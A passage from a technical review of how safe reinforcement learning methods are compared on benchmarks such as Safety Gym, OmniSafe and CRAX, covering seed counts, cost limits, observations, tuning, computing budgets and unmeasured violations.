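Other readings of the 1.27 also leave it unclear whether CCE's cost meets the limit of 1. If 1.27 is a standard error (the standard deviation divided by √n), the interval runs from below zero to 5.4. If it is the half-width of a 95 per cent interval, the range is 0.6 to 3.1. Both ranges include the limit. If it is the spread of single test episodes, the spread between runs cannot be calculated from it.

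### Averages over several tasks

Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean for summarising several tasks at once. It is the average of the normalised scores from all runs on all tasks, excluding the lowest and highest quarters. A single task with huge scores can't dominate it the way it can dominate an ordinary mean. The interquartile mean also uses more of the data than the median, which stays the same even if nearly half the tasks have a score of zero.

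Agarwal and colleagues recommend estimating uncertainty with a stratified bootstrap. A program draws runs at random from each task's own results, with replacement, until it has as many as before, then recalculates the summary. It repeats this thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the answers. The method doesn't assume that results follow a bell curve, but it can only reuse existing runs, so with three runs on a task, no sample can include a result worse than the worst of the three. They found that the intervals were too narrow with three runs. *Position* (2024), a critique of benchmarking in reinforcement learning, reports a much more pessimistic result, with bootstrap intervals in its experiments becoming reliable only above 100 seeds per algorithm and task.

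Dropping extreme scores is reasonable for return but risky for cost, because the runs with the highest costs may be the ones that wreck the robot. *SafeDreamer* reports an interquartile mean over 25 runs on image tasks, which leaves out the six highest costs, so six disastrous runs could have no effect on it. *SafeDreamer* also reports the ordinary mean, which those runs would raise.

A mean cost below the limit can still hide a run that exceeds it. On CarGoal1, OmniSafe's off-policy results give SAC with PID control a cost of 6.67 ± 14.91, against a limit of 25. That result would be consistent with four runs with no cost and a fifth with a cost of about 33. Charts can also omit the worst violations. OmniSafe's *Case Study* shows the distribution of episode costs during training over five seeds and uses the largest violations as one sign of instability. But its charts leave out every point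 more than three standard deviations from the mean, which removes the largest violations first.

### Reporting failures and the worst run

Researchers should also report, for each method and task, the share of seeds that end with a feasible policy and the total training cost of the worst seed. Suppose five runs have total training costs of 38,000, 40,000, 42,000, 45,000 and 160,000. The median is 42,000 and the mean is 65,000, but someone who trains a single robot has, on this evidence, roughly a one-in-five chance of a run as bad as 160,000. The worst of ten runs will usually be worse than the worst of three, so comparing worst seeds requires the same number of seeds for every method.

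The share of feasible seeds needs its own confidence interval. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) uses the Wilson interval, which still works when every run succeeds. If all 50 runs succeed, the true success rate could plausibly be as low as 92.9 per cent. The same formula gives lower bounds of 72 per cent for ten out of ten and 57 per cent for five out of five. A seed should count as a success only if its policy is feasible and reaches the minimum return.

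A yes-or-no verdict on each run is very sensitive to noise in testing. In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) trained two kinds of agent on a grid-world task with 30 seeds each, then tested every saved policy three more times to separate real differences between seeds from luck in the test episodes. Luck in testing accounted for 76 per cent of the variation in the verdict "task acquired". Detecting a gap of ten percentage points would take about 100 seeds with that verdict, but only about ten with the final success rate. The task had no cost limit, but a verdict on feasibility from ten test episodes has the same weakness. Running 100 or more test episodes per policy takes much less computation than training more agents.

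Seeds used to choose a method's settings shouldn't count towards its results, because the chosen settings may have done well on those seeds by chance. Reveron-Fonseca chose learning rates on three separate seeds and left those seeds out of every evaluation. When *RLDISCOVER* retested algorithms that had been selected from many candidates, their scores fell on seven of nine tasks.

### Seed counts in the published comparisons

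Few of the main studies use ten or more seeds. The table also includes FSRL's *Benchmarks*, the published results of another library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms.

| Study | Main methods | Seeds per method and task |
|---|---|---|
| Ray and colleagues | CPO, PPO- and TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 |
| Liu and colleagues | RCE | 3 |
| Zanger and colleagues | CPO trained on predicted data | 4 (baselines 2) |
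| Jayant and Bhatnagar | MBPPO-Lagrangian, SafeLOOP | 8 |
| As and colleagues | LAMBDA | 5 |
| Hogewind and colleagues | Safe SLAC | 3 |
| *SafeDreamer* | SafeDreamer | 5 |
| Nishimoto and Matsubara | STICA | 3 |
| OmniSafe | all families | 5 in its example scripts |
| FSRL | model-free methods | 3 |
| Zhang and colleagues | ADRC and PID penalties | 5 |
| *SGPC* | off-policy methods | 5 |
| Tomilin and colleagues | model-free methods | 10 (20 in the seed study) |

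Among the model-based studies in the table, Jayant and Bhatnagar's uses the most seeds, which makes their result of 60 per cent fewer violations more credible than a similar result from three runs. Computing time is one obstacle to using more seeds. SafeLOOP takes 51 hours per run, so ten seeds on one task would take three weeks on a single machine. Ten seeds of STICA would take about seven weeks. When time is short, it is better to test fewer tasks with ten seeds each than many tasks with three, because a failure that affects one run in five has about an even chance of not appearing in three runs.

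## Matching cost limits, environments and implementations

Extra seeds make a method's average more precise, but they can't correct for testing two methods under different conditions. In the published comparisons, model-based and model-free agents often had different cost limits and sensor readings, and very different amounts of computing. These differences can change a result by a factor of two or three, which is as large as many of the advantages researchers report for new methods.

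### Cost limits

OmniSafe published its model-based results with a cost limit of 1 and its off-policy results with a limit of 25. On PointGoal1, SafeLOOP finishes with a cost of 0.04 and SAC-Lagrangian with 19.2. Both agents met their limits, so this almost 500-fold difference doesn't show that SafeLOOP is that much safer. SAC-Lagrangian had no incentive to reduce cost further, because its penalty weight falls whenever cost is below 25. The model-based methods also trained for only one million steps, compared with three million for the off-policy methods on navigation tasks.

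Agents that ignore cost are easier to compare because cost limits don't affect them. On PointGoal1, the planner PETS reached a return of 27.7 with a cost of 49, compared with 27.0 and 68 for plain SAC and 27.3 and 51 for plain TD3. On CarGoal1, PETS reached a return of 33.1 with a cost of 61, compared with 35.7 and 55 for SAC. PETS needed a third of the steps, but the trained agents had roughly similar costs. Different cost limits could therefore explain much of the gap between the constrained agents, although the planners also had easier observations.

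Latyshev and colleagues ran PPO-Lagrangian with limits of 2 and 25 on all seven of their tasks, for five million steps each.

| Task | Return (2) | Return (25) | Final cost (2) | Final cost (25) | Cost rate (2) | Cost rate (25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 8.5 | 14.5 | 13.5 | 19.7 | 0.0222 | 0.0361 |
| PointGoal2 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 35.9 | 33.7 | 0.0397 | 0.0570 |
| PointPush1 | 1.5 | 4.4 | 33.5 | 24.2 | 0.0123 | 0.0276 |
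| PointButton1 | 0.2 | 3.7 | 43.7 | 33.6 | 0.0395 | 0.0392 |
| CarGoal1 | 3.5 | 18.4 | 7.5 | 30.5 | 0.0214 | 0.0345 |
| DoggoGoal1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 21.8 | 0.0249 | 0.0376 |
| AntGoal1 | 0.2 | 5.1 | 0 | 23.6 | 0.0220 | 0.0638 |

Latyshev and colleagues conclude that a cost limit of 2 was worse than a limit of 25 for both reward and safety. Their results support this for return but are mixed for safety. The tighter limit lowered the cost rate on six of the seven tasks, and on PointGoal1 it reduced unsafe training steps from about 180,000 to 111,000. But the final policy met the limit of 2 only on DoggoGoal1 and AntGoal1, where the robot had learned almost nothing. On three tasks, final cost was higher under the limit of 2 than under 25, though the runs varied so much that chance may explain this.

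A tight limit can stop learning and still be exceeded, probably because staying within it takes skill. If driving through a hazard takes ten steps, a limit of 25 allows five crossings in two episodes, while a limit of 2 allows one crossing in five episodes. A robot that can't steer well yet will exceed the tighter limit, and the rising penalty then discourages it from moving and practising, as probably happened with Doggo. It may still exceed the limit because it can drift into a hazard or a gremlin can run into it.

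Compliance with a low limit is also harder to measure. In a batch of 20 episodes, a policy exactly at a limit of 2 makes about four crossings. If crossings happen independently, that number typically varies by about two between batches, so the measured cost varies by about half the limit. At a limit of 25, it varies by only about 14 per cent of the limit. The *SafeDreamer* paper also attributes the poor results of model-free Lagrangian methods at low limits to errors in the cost critic. An error of 5 per episode is a fifth of a limit of 25 but more than twice a limit of 2.

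### Thresholds inside a planner

Planners have the same problem. Latyshev and colleagues tested a planner with fixed thresholds of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 25 on predicted long-term cost. Early in training the policy is unsafe, so the cost networks predict a high cost for nearly every plan, which severely limits what the agent can explore. Return started to rise only once the predictions fell below the threshold. The agent hardly learned with very low thresholds, and violations rose steeply with higher ones.

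They also tried counting only the cost predicted within the three planned steps. The agent then learned faster, because its early cost predictions were too low and it explored freely. But a threshold of 1 allows a plan with one violation every three steps, or about 70 in an episode of 200 steps. The agent stayed safe only with much smaller thresholds, which reduced return considerably. SPOWL's moving standard avoids the need to choose a fixed threshold.

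A threshold on long-term cost also has a different unit from a cost limit per episode. If an agent incurs cost at a steady rate ρ per step, and γ is the discount factor, its discounted long-term cost is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\rho=\frac{\rho}{1-\gamma}$$

With γ at 0.99, a limit of 25 per 1,000 steps corresponds to a discounted long-term cost of 2.5. SPOWL's target of 0.1 would then correspond to one unsafe step per episode, which is much closer to OmniSafe's limit of 1 than to the usual 25. With γ at 0.997, as in SafeDreamer's settings, the same target would mean only 0.3 unsafe steps per episode. Readers can't make this conversion if a paper gives a threshold without its discount factor.

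### How return changes with the limit

Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian in CRAX with cost limits of 15, 25 and 35. The method adapted to all three, but lowering the limit by 10 reduced return much more than raising the limit by 10 increased it.

For the best possible policies, tightening the cost limit loses at least as much return as loosening it by the same amount gains. Suppose a coin toss before each episode chooses between the best policy for a limit of 15 and the best for a limit of 35. The average cost is at most 25, and the average return is halfway between the returns of the two policies. The best policy for a limit of 25 must do at least this well, so lowering the limit from 25 to 15 loses at least as much return as raising it to 35 gains. Trained agents may not follow this rule exactly, but it is a good reason not to estimate a method's return at a limit of 2 by drawing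 a straight line through its results at 25 and 35.

The CRAX results are compatible with the failures at a limit of 2. Tomilin and colleagues trained for 500 million steps, a hundred times as many as Latyshev and colleagues, and never set the limit below 15.

Model-based agents also lose return under tighter limits. *SafeDreamer* tested different cost limits on the variant that trains a policy inside the model, using eight million steps on PointGoal1 and four million on PointGoal2. Lower limits brought cost closer to zero on both tasks and tended to reduce return on PointGoal1. With a limit of zero, this variant could still learn some tasks but needed more data.

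### What OmniSafe's "-modelbased" tasks change

The planners in OmniSafe's results ran on tasks with names like SafetyPointGoal1-v0-modelbased. The published code for these variants (OmniSafe, 2023) removes the suffix and loads the ordinary task, so the robot, layouts, reward and measured cost are the same. The observation differs, as shown here for PointGoal1.

| Information | Standard task | "-modelbased" variant |
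|---|---|---|
| Motion sensors | 12 numbers | 7 numbers |
| Goal | 16 lidar readings | 2 coordinates |
| Eight hazards | 16 lidar readings | 16 coordinates |
| Vase | 16 lidar readings | nothing |
| Robot's position and orientation | nothing separate | 4 numbers |
| Total | 60 | 29 |

Coordinates are much easier to predict than lidar. The simulated lidar divides the robot's surroundings into 16 sectors of 22.5 degrees. Each object produces a reading of

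$$\frac{\max(0,\;3-\text{distance})}{3}$$

in its own sector and weaker readings in the two neighbouring ones. A hazard 0.3 units away gives 0.9, and an empty sector reads 0. If two hazards lie in the same direction, only the closer one counts. When the robot turns, readings shift from sector to sector, and a hazard that was hidden behind another can suddenly appear. Coordinates have no such jumps. If the robot drives straight ahead by 0.05 units, the forward coordinate of every object falls by 0.05.

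Zanger and colleagues blamed correlated sensor readings and the robot's partial view when their ensemble method failed on Safety Gym. Exact coordinates remove most of both problems. (The vase is an exception, since the robot can still bump into it but no longer senses it.)

The variant also supplies a function that calculates cost from predicted coordinates. By default, it returns 1 if the robot is within 0.2 units of the centre of any hazard and 0 otherwise. A planner that uses this function does not have to learn the cost of hazards by touching them, which could reduce violations early in training independently of any benefit from planning.

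Training SAC-Lagrangian on the same 29 numbers would show how much of the planners' advantage comes from the observations. The reverse test, planning from lidar, would take more work because the published code's `use_lidar` option changes only the declared size of the observation. The environment still returns coordinates, and a separate function converts them to lidar readings.

### Hand-built lidar in other experiments

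The conversion function also shows how an agent can avoid predicting lidar. It takes the robot's position and orientation, looks up the true positions of the goal and hazards, and calculates the lidar readings. A model then only has to predict how the robot moves, and the function fills in the rest of the observation for the policy.

Latyshev and colleagues object that MBPPO-Lagrangian relies on manually generated lidar of this general kind, which makes the method hard to use on other benchmarks. It would also be hard to use on a physical robot, unless a map or tracking system supplied the positions of all the obstacles.

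Model-based experiments commonly modify the state representation to make the model easier to learn. The *SafeDreamer* experiments with vector observations did this, following Liu and colleagues, Sikchi and colleagues, and Jayant and Bhatnagar. Latyshev and colleagues instead gave every method motion sensors and lidar, which makes their comparison of model-based and model-free methods fairer in this respect.

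The term "lidar" needs a definition because the Safety-Gymnasium documentation describes two kinds. "Natural" lidar returns the distance to the object it hits, or −1 if it hits nothing, while "pseudo" lidar checks the position of every object of one type and fills in the corresponding readings. Goal readings in Safety-Gymnasium's standard Goal task run from 0 to 1, which matches the pseudo version.

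### Cameras and versions of the suite

Results from camera images and vectors should be compared separately. Tomilin and colleagues trained plain PPO and three constrained methods on both kinds of observation. Every method earned less reward with a camera on the robot than with vectors, and even less with an external camera. The constrained methods also had more trouble staying within the cost limit when trained on images. On five of the eight tasks, no method, not even plain PPO, learned anything useful from images.

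Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium share task names, but their robots move slightly differently. Ji and colleagues adjusted the physical parameters of Safety-Gymnasium's Point and Car robots to stop them oscillating excessively. A steadier robot may run into fewer hazards and is probably easier to model. The cameras can also differ, as they did between LAMBDA's original experiments and the *SafeDreamer* rerun.

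Tomilin and colleagues tested how much changing the simulator and code can affect results. They trained PPO-Lagrangian on the Ant velocity task in CRAX, and again in Safety-Gymnasium with OmniSafe's code, using ten seeds, two million steps and a cost limit of 25 in both. Both versions reached a return of about 3,000, with cost oscillating around the limit. But the CRAX version levelled off after about one million steps, compared with about 1.9 million for the OmniSafe version, and overshot the limit less.

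CRAX and OmniSafe resolved physical contacts differently and used different network sizes and optimizer settings. CRAX maps every action into the allowed range, whereas OmniSafe samples actions that can fall outside it, which the simulator then clips. The reward penalizes large actions, so the OmniSafe agent started at a return of about −175 and the CRAX agent at about −10.

The final scores agreed, but the number of steps needed to reach them differed by almost a factor of two, even though the algorithm was the same and the task was nominally the same. If a model-based method from one codebase learns twice as fast as a baseline from another, the code alone could therefore account for the difference in sample efficiency.

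### Action repeat

Many agents apply each action for several simulator steps before choosing another. SafeDreamer applies each action for four steps, so it makes 250 decisions in a 1,000-step episode.

Researchers have to say whether they count simulator steps or the agent's decisions. The model-based training code in OmniSafe (2023) counts every simulator step, so a million steps means a million simulator steps regardless of how many times each action is repeated. If each action is repeated four times, counting decisions would give 250,000 steps for the same run, and the agent would appear to learn four times as fast.

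Action repeat can also distort the cost rate. If an agent repeats each action for four simulator steps, a 1,000-step episode contains 250 decisions. An episode with 25 unsafe steps then has a cost rate of 0.025 per simulator step or 0.1 per decision. If the program records cost only on the last of the four repeated steps, it misses many violations and the agent looks safer than it is.

Repeating actions also changes how difficult the task is. If each action is repeated four times, a plan of 15 decisions reaches 60 simulator steps ahead instead of 15, which helps a planner detect hazards earlier. But the robot can't correct its course within those four steps, which makes precise steering harder. The best value may therefore differ between methods. For its rerun of Safe SLAC, *SafeDreamer* raised the repeat from 2 to 4 because the change had helped LAMBDA and SafeDreamer. This gave all three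 methods the same setting, but it doesn't show that 4 suits Safe SLAC.

### Tuning

The clip, an ordinary PPO setting, can matter more than the choice of algorithm. It limits each update by removing the incentive to move the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one outside a set range. That range is 0.7 to 1.3 for a clip of 0.3, and 0.9 to 1.1 for a clip of 0.1. The default settings in CRAX come from Brax, an earlier simulator whose developers tuned them for unconstrained running and walking.

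Tomilin and colleagues changed one setting at a time, over 300 million steps with three seeds. The table gives returns on the easiest level of Point Push. FOCOPS doesn't use a clip.

| Setting | PPO-Lagrangian | PPO with PID | P3O | FOCOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defaults | 25.3 | 31.4 | 34.0 | 50.3 |
| Clip 0.1 instead of 0.3 | 81.2 | 81.4 | 82.1 | – |
| Entropy coefficient 0.02 instead of 0.005 | 70.1 | 69.7 | 74.5 | 29.3 |
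| Learning rate 0.001 instead of 0.0005 | 51.4 | 58.4 | 60.2 | 47.7 |

Giving every method identical settings favours some over others. FOCOPS is clearly the best of the four with the default settings, but the other three overtake it by about 30 points with the smaller clip. All the costs in this table lie between 24.2 and 25.9, so the extra return didn't come from riskier behaviour. Raising the entropy coefficient, which rewards varied actions, more than doubled the returns of the three PPO-based methods and reduced that of FOCOPS by 40 per cent.

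The effect of the smaller clip depends on the task. On Point Goal, it added only about three points to returns of about 34. Chance also affects the results, since there were three seeds. With the same settings, PPO with PID control had a return of 31.4 on Point Push after 300 million steps in one set of runs and 20.8 after 500 million in another. Noise could easily explain gaps of ten points, but not a rise of about 50 points in three related methods.

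Safety-specific settings, such as the learning rate of the penalty weight, mattered less and changed the returns of the three PPO-based methods by a factor of about 2.5 at most. Final cost stayed close to the limit in most configurations. The sweeps cover only final results, so they don't show how the clip affects violations during training.

Given these numbers, a new method that doubles the return of PPO-Lagrangian may only have beaten a badly tuned baseline. *SafeDreamer* enlarged the model-free networks from two layers of 64 units to four layers of 512 to match the model-based agents. But larger networks often need different learning rates and clipping ranges, so matching their size doesn't guarantee a fair comparison.

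### When the same method gives different results

Even standard algorithms can get different results in different popular libraries. OmniSafe's developers compared their versions of three algorithms that ignore cost with those in Tianshou and Stable-Baselines3. On the Ant velocity task, SAC had a return of 5,456 in OmniSafe, 6,012 in Tianshou and 2,405 in Stable-Baselines3. The ranking was reversed for DDPG, which had returns of 861, 309 and 2,655, respectively. Stable-Baselines3 used separate settings for each task, while OmniSafe used the same settings for all of them, so both the code and the tuning may have contributed to the differences.

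SafeDreamer's results on PointGoal1 with vector observations are also hard to reconcile. The original experiments show nearly zero cost and higher return than the baselines, but only as curves. When Latyshev and colleagues reran the agent for five million steps, its return was 12.0 ± 4.0 and its cost was 10.3 ± 9.5.

- The original used a modified state representation, while the rerun used motion sensors and lidar.
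- The original calculated cost from the reconstructed observation with a limit of zero. Latyshev and colleagues don't describe how their rerun handled cost.
- SafeDreamer has three variants, and the rerun's results don't identify which one they belong to.
- The planner's settings differ between vectors and images. With vectors, it adds 25 action sequences from the policy to its 500 random ones, and with images it adds none.
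- The developers of SafeDreamer recommend tuning the penalty settings for each new task, which may not have happened.
- The rerun's results varied widely, so a few bad runs could have raised the average cost.

The published evidence doesn't favour any of these explanations. The rerun had a cost of zero on four other tasks, including the more crowded PointGoal2, so the agent could still avoid hazards in principle. Rerunning PointGoal1 with only the state representation changed back to the original would test the first explanation directly.

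### Computing cost

Methods trained for the same number of environment steps can do different amounts of computing per step. In CRAX, PPO trains on each step six times, compared with about 16 times for SAC. SafeDreamer's settings list a "train ratio" of 512, which in Dreamer agents means training replays about 512 stored steps for every new one.

Planning requires extra computation each time the robot acts. SafeDreamer's online planner simulates about 45,000 steps for each decision. SPOWL plans only three steps ahead, partly because computing time grows quickly with the length of the plan, and Latyshev and colleagues acknowledge that SPOWL still needs more computation than model-free methods.

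Two model-free algorithms can also take different amounts of time to run the same number of steps. Tomilin and colleagues ran 500 million steps of the Reacher Reach task on one graphics processor in 13 minutes with PPO and 41 minutes with SAC.

Tuning multiplies the computation required. The CRAX sweep of ordinary settings covered at least 11 configurations of each PPO-based method on three tasks with three seeds, or at least 99 training runs per method. At the speed of plain PPO on Reacher Reach, 99 runs would take about 13 hours. LAMBDA needs about 18 hours for a million steps, so 99 runs of that length would take about 74 days. Few researchers can spend that long tuning a model-based method they didn't develop, so they tend to run it with its published settings, whether or not these suit the new task.

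Tuning also causes violations that no results table includes. LAMBDA took about 34,000 unsafe steps to learn PointGoal1. Trying 11 configurations with three seeds each would add about 1.1 million more, if every run were like the published one. These extra violations are harmless in a simulator, but on a physical robot they would far outweigh any reduction in the final training run. A method that works with its default settings therefore has a safety advantage over one that needs a search.

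The budget to equalise depends on what is scarce. If each real step risks damage, methods should be compared over the same number of environment steps, and it is reasonable to spend hours of computing to save steps. If training happens entirely in a simulator, a model-free method could use those hours to collect far more data.

### A checklist for matching two methods

- Use the same cost limit for both, and run both at a second one, such as 2 as well as 25. Convert any threshold on discounted or short-term cost into unsafe steps per episode.
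- Give both methods the same observations. State whether either one knows the exact positions of objects or has a ready-made cost function.
- Name the suite, its version and the full task name, including any suffix, and list the cameras if the agents use images.
- Count simulator steps, add up cost over every repeated step, and choose the action repeat separately for each method.
- Allow both methods the same number of tuning configurations, on seeds that don't count towards the results. For PPO-based baselines, include the clip and the entropy coefficient.
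- Check that each baseline reproduces a published score from another source before comparing anything with it.
- Report gradient updates per environment step, predicted steps per decision, hours per run and the hardware, along with the number of tuning runs.
- Where a difference can't be removed, run the baseline under both conditions. SAC-Lagrangian with lidar and again with coordinates, for example, would show how much the observations matter.

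## Checking what the benchmarks leave out

Two training runs with identical settings can still differ in how many safety violations occurred before their first step. The benchmark tasks also simplify danger in ways that may favor either model-based or model-free methods.

### Violations outside the count

Total training cost covers only a single training run. It leaves out unsafe steps taken during tuning runs, which for LAMBDA could outnumber those in the final run by thirty to one. It also leaves out unsafe steps taken to collect any data or train any starting policy that the agent receives.

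Liu and colleagues' planner, RCE, took only 16 unsafe steps in its first 10,000 on PointGoal1, but they accept that an agent with no prior knowledge will break constraints early in training. They consider this tolerable if the damage is minor, as when a tomato-picking robot bruises some tomatoes. They also consider it tolerable if the agent learns in a simulator or from historical unsafe data, such as a public dataset, and only the trained policy runs in the real world. Their appendix adds that it would be unrealistic to make a real robot violate constraints repeatedly to collect the unsafe data their model needs.

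Whether violations in stored data should count depends on why they happened. Records of past car crashes already exist, so an agent that learns from them causes no new harm. If a laboratory drives a robot into obstacles to build a dataset, those collisions should count, although they can be divided among the agents that use the dataset. Off-policy and model-based agents can train on stored data, but an on-policy agent such as PPO-Lagrangian can't use it directly.

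If a simulator is accurate enough, there is much less reason to compare sample efficiency, because a model-free agent can take 500 million steps in it without damaging anything. Only violations after the policy moves to the real robot matter. The expected advantage of model-based methods therefore applies mainly where no adequate simulator exists. Ray and colleagues expected such cases to become more common, especially where AI systems interact with people, because human behaviour is hard to simulate.

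### Two methods designed to stay safe throughout learning

Two model-based methods from 2026, by overlapping groups at ETH Zurich, are designed to keep every policy within the cost limit during training. Both need substantial knowledge at the start.

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, present SOOPER, which starts with a cautious policy that already meets the limit. At each step, the agent proposes an action a_t in state s_t, and the robot carries it out only if

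$$\sum_{\tau<t}\gamma^\tau c_\tau+\gamma^t\,\hat Q_c(s_t,a_t)<d$$

The sum is the discounted cost so far in the episode. Q̂_c is a pessimistic estimate of all later cost if the robot takes the proposed action and then follows the cautious policy. It includes a penalty wherever the networks in an ensemble disagree. If the total reaches the limit d, the cautious policy chooses the action instead. Suppose the limit is 25, the cost so far is 18, and the estimate for cutting a corner is 9. Ignoring discounting, the total is 27, so the cautious policy takes over.

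The agent improves by practising in its learned model. A simulated episode ends when the cautious policy would take over, and the agent receives a low estimate of what that policy would have earned from there. The agent therefore learns to keep control whenever it can safely earn more by itself. When simulated episodes did not end early, SOOPER still incurred high safety costs on a cart-pole task and a simulated race car.

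SBSRL, the method in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, assumes that at least one policy meets the safety limit, with some margin, under every version of the dynamics consistent with the agent's initial knowledge. In each episode, it chooses the policy with the highest predicted reward among those that meet a slightly stricter limit in every sampled model. The policy must also visit enough unfamiliar situations to be informative. Exploration ends when no safe policy would provide much new information.

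Only some of the tests use Safety Gym tasks. Several others come from RWRL, a suite of simulated control problems with safety limits and altered physics.

| Method | Tasks | Safety Gym? | Starting knowledge | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOOPER | Five simulated tasks with changed dynamics | Partly; the rest are RWRL tasks and a race car | Policy trained under different dynamics | SAILR, CRPO, primal-dual |
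| SOOPER | PointGoal1 | Yes | Policy trained on 2 million stored transitions | The same methods |
| SOOPER | Real race car | No | Policy from a simulator or from 25,000 real transitions | Its starting policy |
| SBSRL | Pendulum and cart-pole | No | Existing data for cart-pole, none for pendulum | ActSafe; SBSRL with only the average model |
| SBSRL with neural networks | Five simulated tasks | Partly; it also uses RWRL | Data from a possibly unsafe policy | MBPO, SOOPER |
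| SBSRL with neural networks | Real race car | No | 25,000 real transitions from a safe policy | SBSRL with only the average prediction |

SAILR switches to a backup policy when an action looks dangerous. CRPO improves reward when the estimated cost is within the limit and lowers cost when it is not. The primal-dual baseline adjusts a penalty weight. MBPO trains a policy on short model predictions without added pessimism about cost.

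Wendl and colleagues report that SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout training on every task. They usually measured this by averaging cost over 128 episodes, so single episodes may have exceeded the limit. They present the results as charts and don't give the total number of unsafe steps, so SOOPER can't be compared on that measure with SPOWL, which took 66,500 unsafe steps on PointGoal1.

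SBSRL's only exact violation figures are for the pendulum and cart-pole. It had no violations on the pendulum with any of three ways of sampling models, and none on the cart-pole with two of them. With the third, the worst test episode exceeded the limit by an average of 0.025 ± 0.057 over five seeds, which is consistent with one seed going over by about 0.13 and the other four staying within the limit. The cost there is the cart's distance from the centre, with a limit of 1.5, so the figure isn't a count of unsafe steps. For the neural-network version, which the theoretical guarantee doesn't cover, the paper reports safety throughout training across 25 runs per task, but only as curves.

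The simulated baselines also appear to be model-based, so these experiments don't compare model-based with model-free methods. They do show that pessimism matters, since MBPO, which has a model but no extra caution, exceeded the limit on some tasks, as did SBSRL when it relied on the average model.

Experiments by Wendl and colleagues also show how much a starting policy can contribute. They halved the goal's radius in PointGoal1 from 0.3 to 0.15 and tested two agents that learned from scratch but could still fall back on a safe policy. Neither learned the task within 200 episodes, but SOOPER did by refining a policy trained on the larger goal. A model-free baseline would need the same starting policy for a fair comparison.

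SOOPER's dataset for PointGoal1 has 2 million stored transitions, twice as many steps as LAMBDA took to learn the task from scratch. If the robot that collected them averaged 25 unsafe steps per episode, the dataset would contain 50,000 unsafe steps, compared with an estimated 34,000 over LAMBDA's whole training run. Collecting the data with an agent that ignores safety could easily double the 50,000. A robot that has to gather its own data could therefore commit more violations before SOOPER's safe online training begins than it would have during ordinary training.

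### A graze counts as much as a crash

Safety Gym's default cost is 1 for each step with any unsafe interaction, whatever the force. A robot that crosses a hazard twice as fast spends half as many steps inside it, so it incurs half the cost. If the hazard represented an object the robot could hit, the faster robot would have four times the kinetic energy. Ray and colleagues argue that equal total costs usually mean equal risk, but this holds only when violations are about equally serious.

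Other tasks already grade violations by severity. The race-car experiments grade a collision by its kinetic energy, so ramming a tyre counts as far worse than touching it. In CRAX, the path task for a two-legged robot grades a violation by how deep a foot lands in a hazard, and a task with a low ceiling grades it by how far the robot rises above the ceiling.

It is unclear whether the default cost favours either model-based or model-free agents. Planners tend to exploit small model errors by passing too close to hazards, so a cost that is the same for a graze as for a crash may make model-based agents look more dangerous than they are. But if those agents also drive faster because they have learned the task better, the default cost would understate the harm they do. Testing both families under both kinds of cost and recording impact speeds would show which effect is larger.

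### The robot always gets another episode

In the standard tasks, the robot continues after a violation, and every episode ends with a reset to a new layout. A real robot may break, and someone has to carry it back to the start. Wendl et al. and *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* both list their dependence on resets as a limitation.

Low violation totals mean little if the first collision would destroy the robot. Even RCE's lowest average, on CarGoal1, was seven unsafe steps in the first 10,000. A better measure for such a robot is the share of training runs with no violations and, for the other runs, the number of steps before the first violation.

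Letting episodes continue after a violation probably helps on-policy model-free methods most, because they discard old data, but this claim rests on reasoning rather than experiments. Model-based agents also need some unsafe examples, unless they are given the cost function.

One proposed definition of safety is that an agent should never enter a state it can't return from. Ray and colleagues reject it because it also rules out good irreversible actions, such as a robot cutting planks to length. The standard tasks have no separate cost for irreversible damage, but this objection doesn't rule one out.

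### The cost signal is free and correct

Safety Gym reports every violation to the agent immediately and without error. Outside a simulator, someone has to decide what counts as unsafe and install sensors to detect it. Ray and colleagues discuss the criticism that constrained reinforcement learning only moves this problem from the reward function to the cost function, and reply that people can teach an agent a cost function through examples or preferences, as they already do for rewards. They also conjecture that costs transfer better between tasks, because a rule against hitting people applies whatever the robot is building.

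If a sensor consistently misses contact at the rear, both model-based and model-free agents can learn to reverse into things while the measured cost stays low, so the omission favours neither. The effect of occasional false readings is harder to predict. A model-based planner may be affected more because its search can select actions that its cost predictor mistakenly rates as safe, but a model-free agent also trains its policy against a learned cost estimate. I know of no comparison on these benchmarks that adds errors to the cost signal for both kinds of agent.

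Model-based agents have an advantage when only they receive a ready-made cost function, as the planners in OmniSafe's special task variants can. This advantage comes from the experimental setup, and giving both kinds of agent the same information would remove it.

### Hazards are common enough to learn from

On PointGoal1, an agent that ignores cost spends about 5 per cent of its steps in unsafe interactions, so a million steps contain about 50,000 examples. Serious accidents in the real world are much rarer. If an accident happens once every 1,000 episodes on average, a run of a million steps has about a 37 per cent chance of containing none.

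Such an accident can also fit within the limit. If it costs 10,000 and happens once in 1,000 episodes, it adds only 10 to the average cost per episode, well below 25. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of research on world-model safety, make the same general point: a limit on expected cost can coexist with a rare catastrophe. A constraint on the probability of a very costly episode would address it more directly:

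$$P\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{T}c_t\ge C\Big)\le p$$

Here C is the cost of an unacceptable episode and p is the highest acceptable probability of such an episode. Ray and colleagues mention this kind of constraint, but in their experiments they limit only the average cost.

Unsafe steps were already scarce enough to make cost harder to learn for RCE and SPOWL, which is indirect evidence that common hazards help model-based methods. Rarer hazards would make cost even harder to learn. They would also hurt on-policy methods, which soon discard the data from the few accidents that occur, so it isn't clear which family would be affected more.

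### Test layouts resemble training layouts

Safety Gym's random layouts stop an agent from memorising a route. But the test layouts come from the same distribution as the training layouts, so good results don't show how the agent would behave with larger hazards, weaker motors or a different floor.

Ray and colleagues propose two kinds of transfer test. In one, the agent keeps the same task but faces new safety requirements, for instance by moving from level 1 to level 2. In the other, it keeps the same safety requirements and learns a new task, which would show whether it forgets how to avoid hazards.

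Model-based methods may have an advantage that the standard tests don't measure. If only the rules change, a model of how the robot moves remains valid, so a planner can apply the new cost function immediately, while a model-free policy would have to learn the new behaviour. If the motors change, however, the model's predictions become wrong, and the planner may choose dangerous actions that the model predicts are safe. These points rest on reasoning, because the transfer results so far don't compare model-based with model-free methods.

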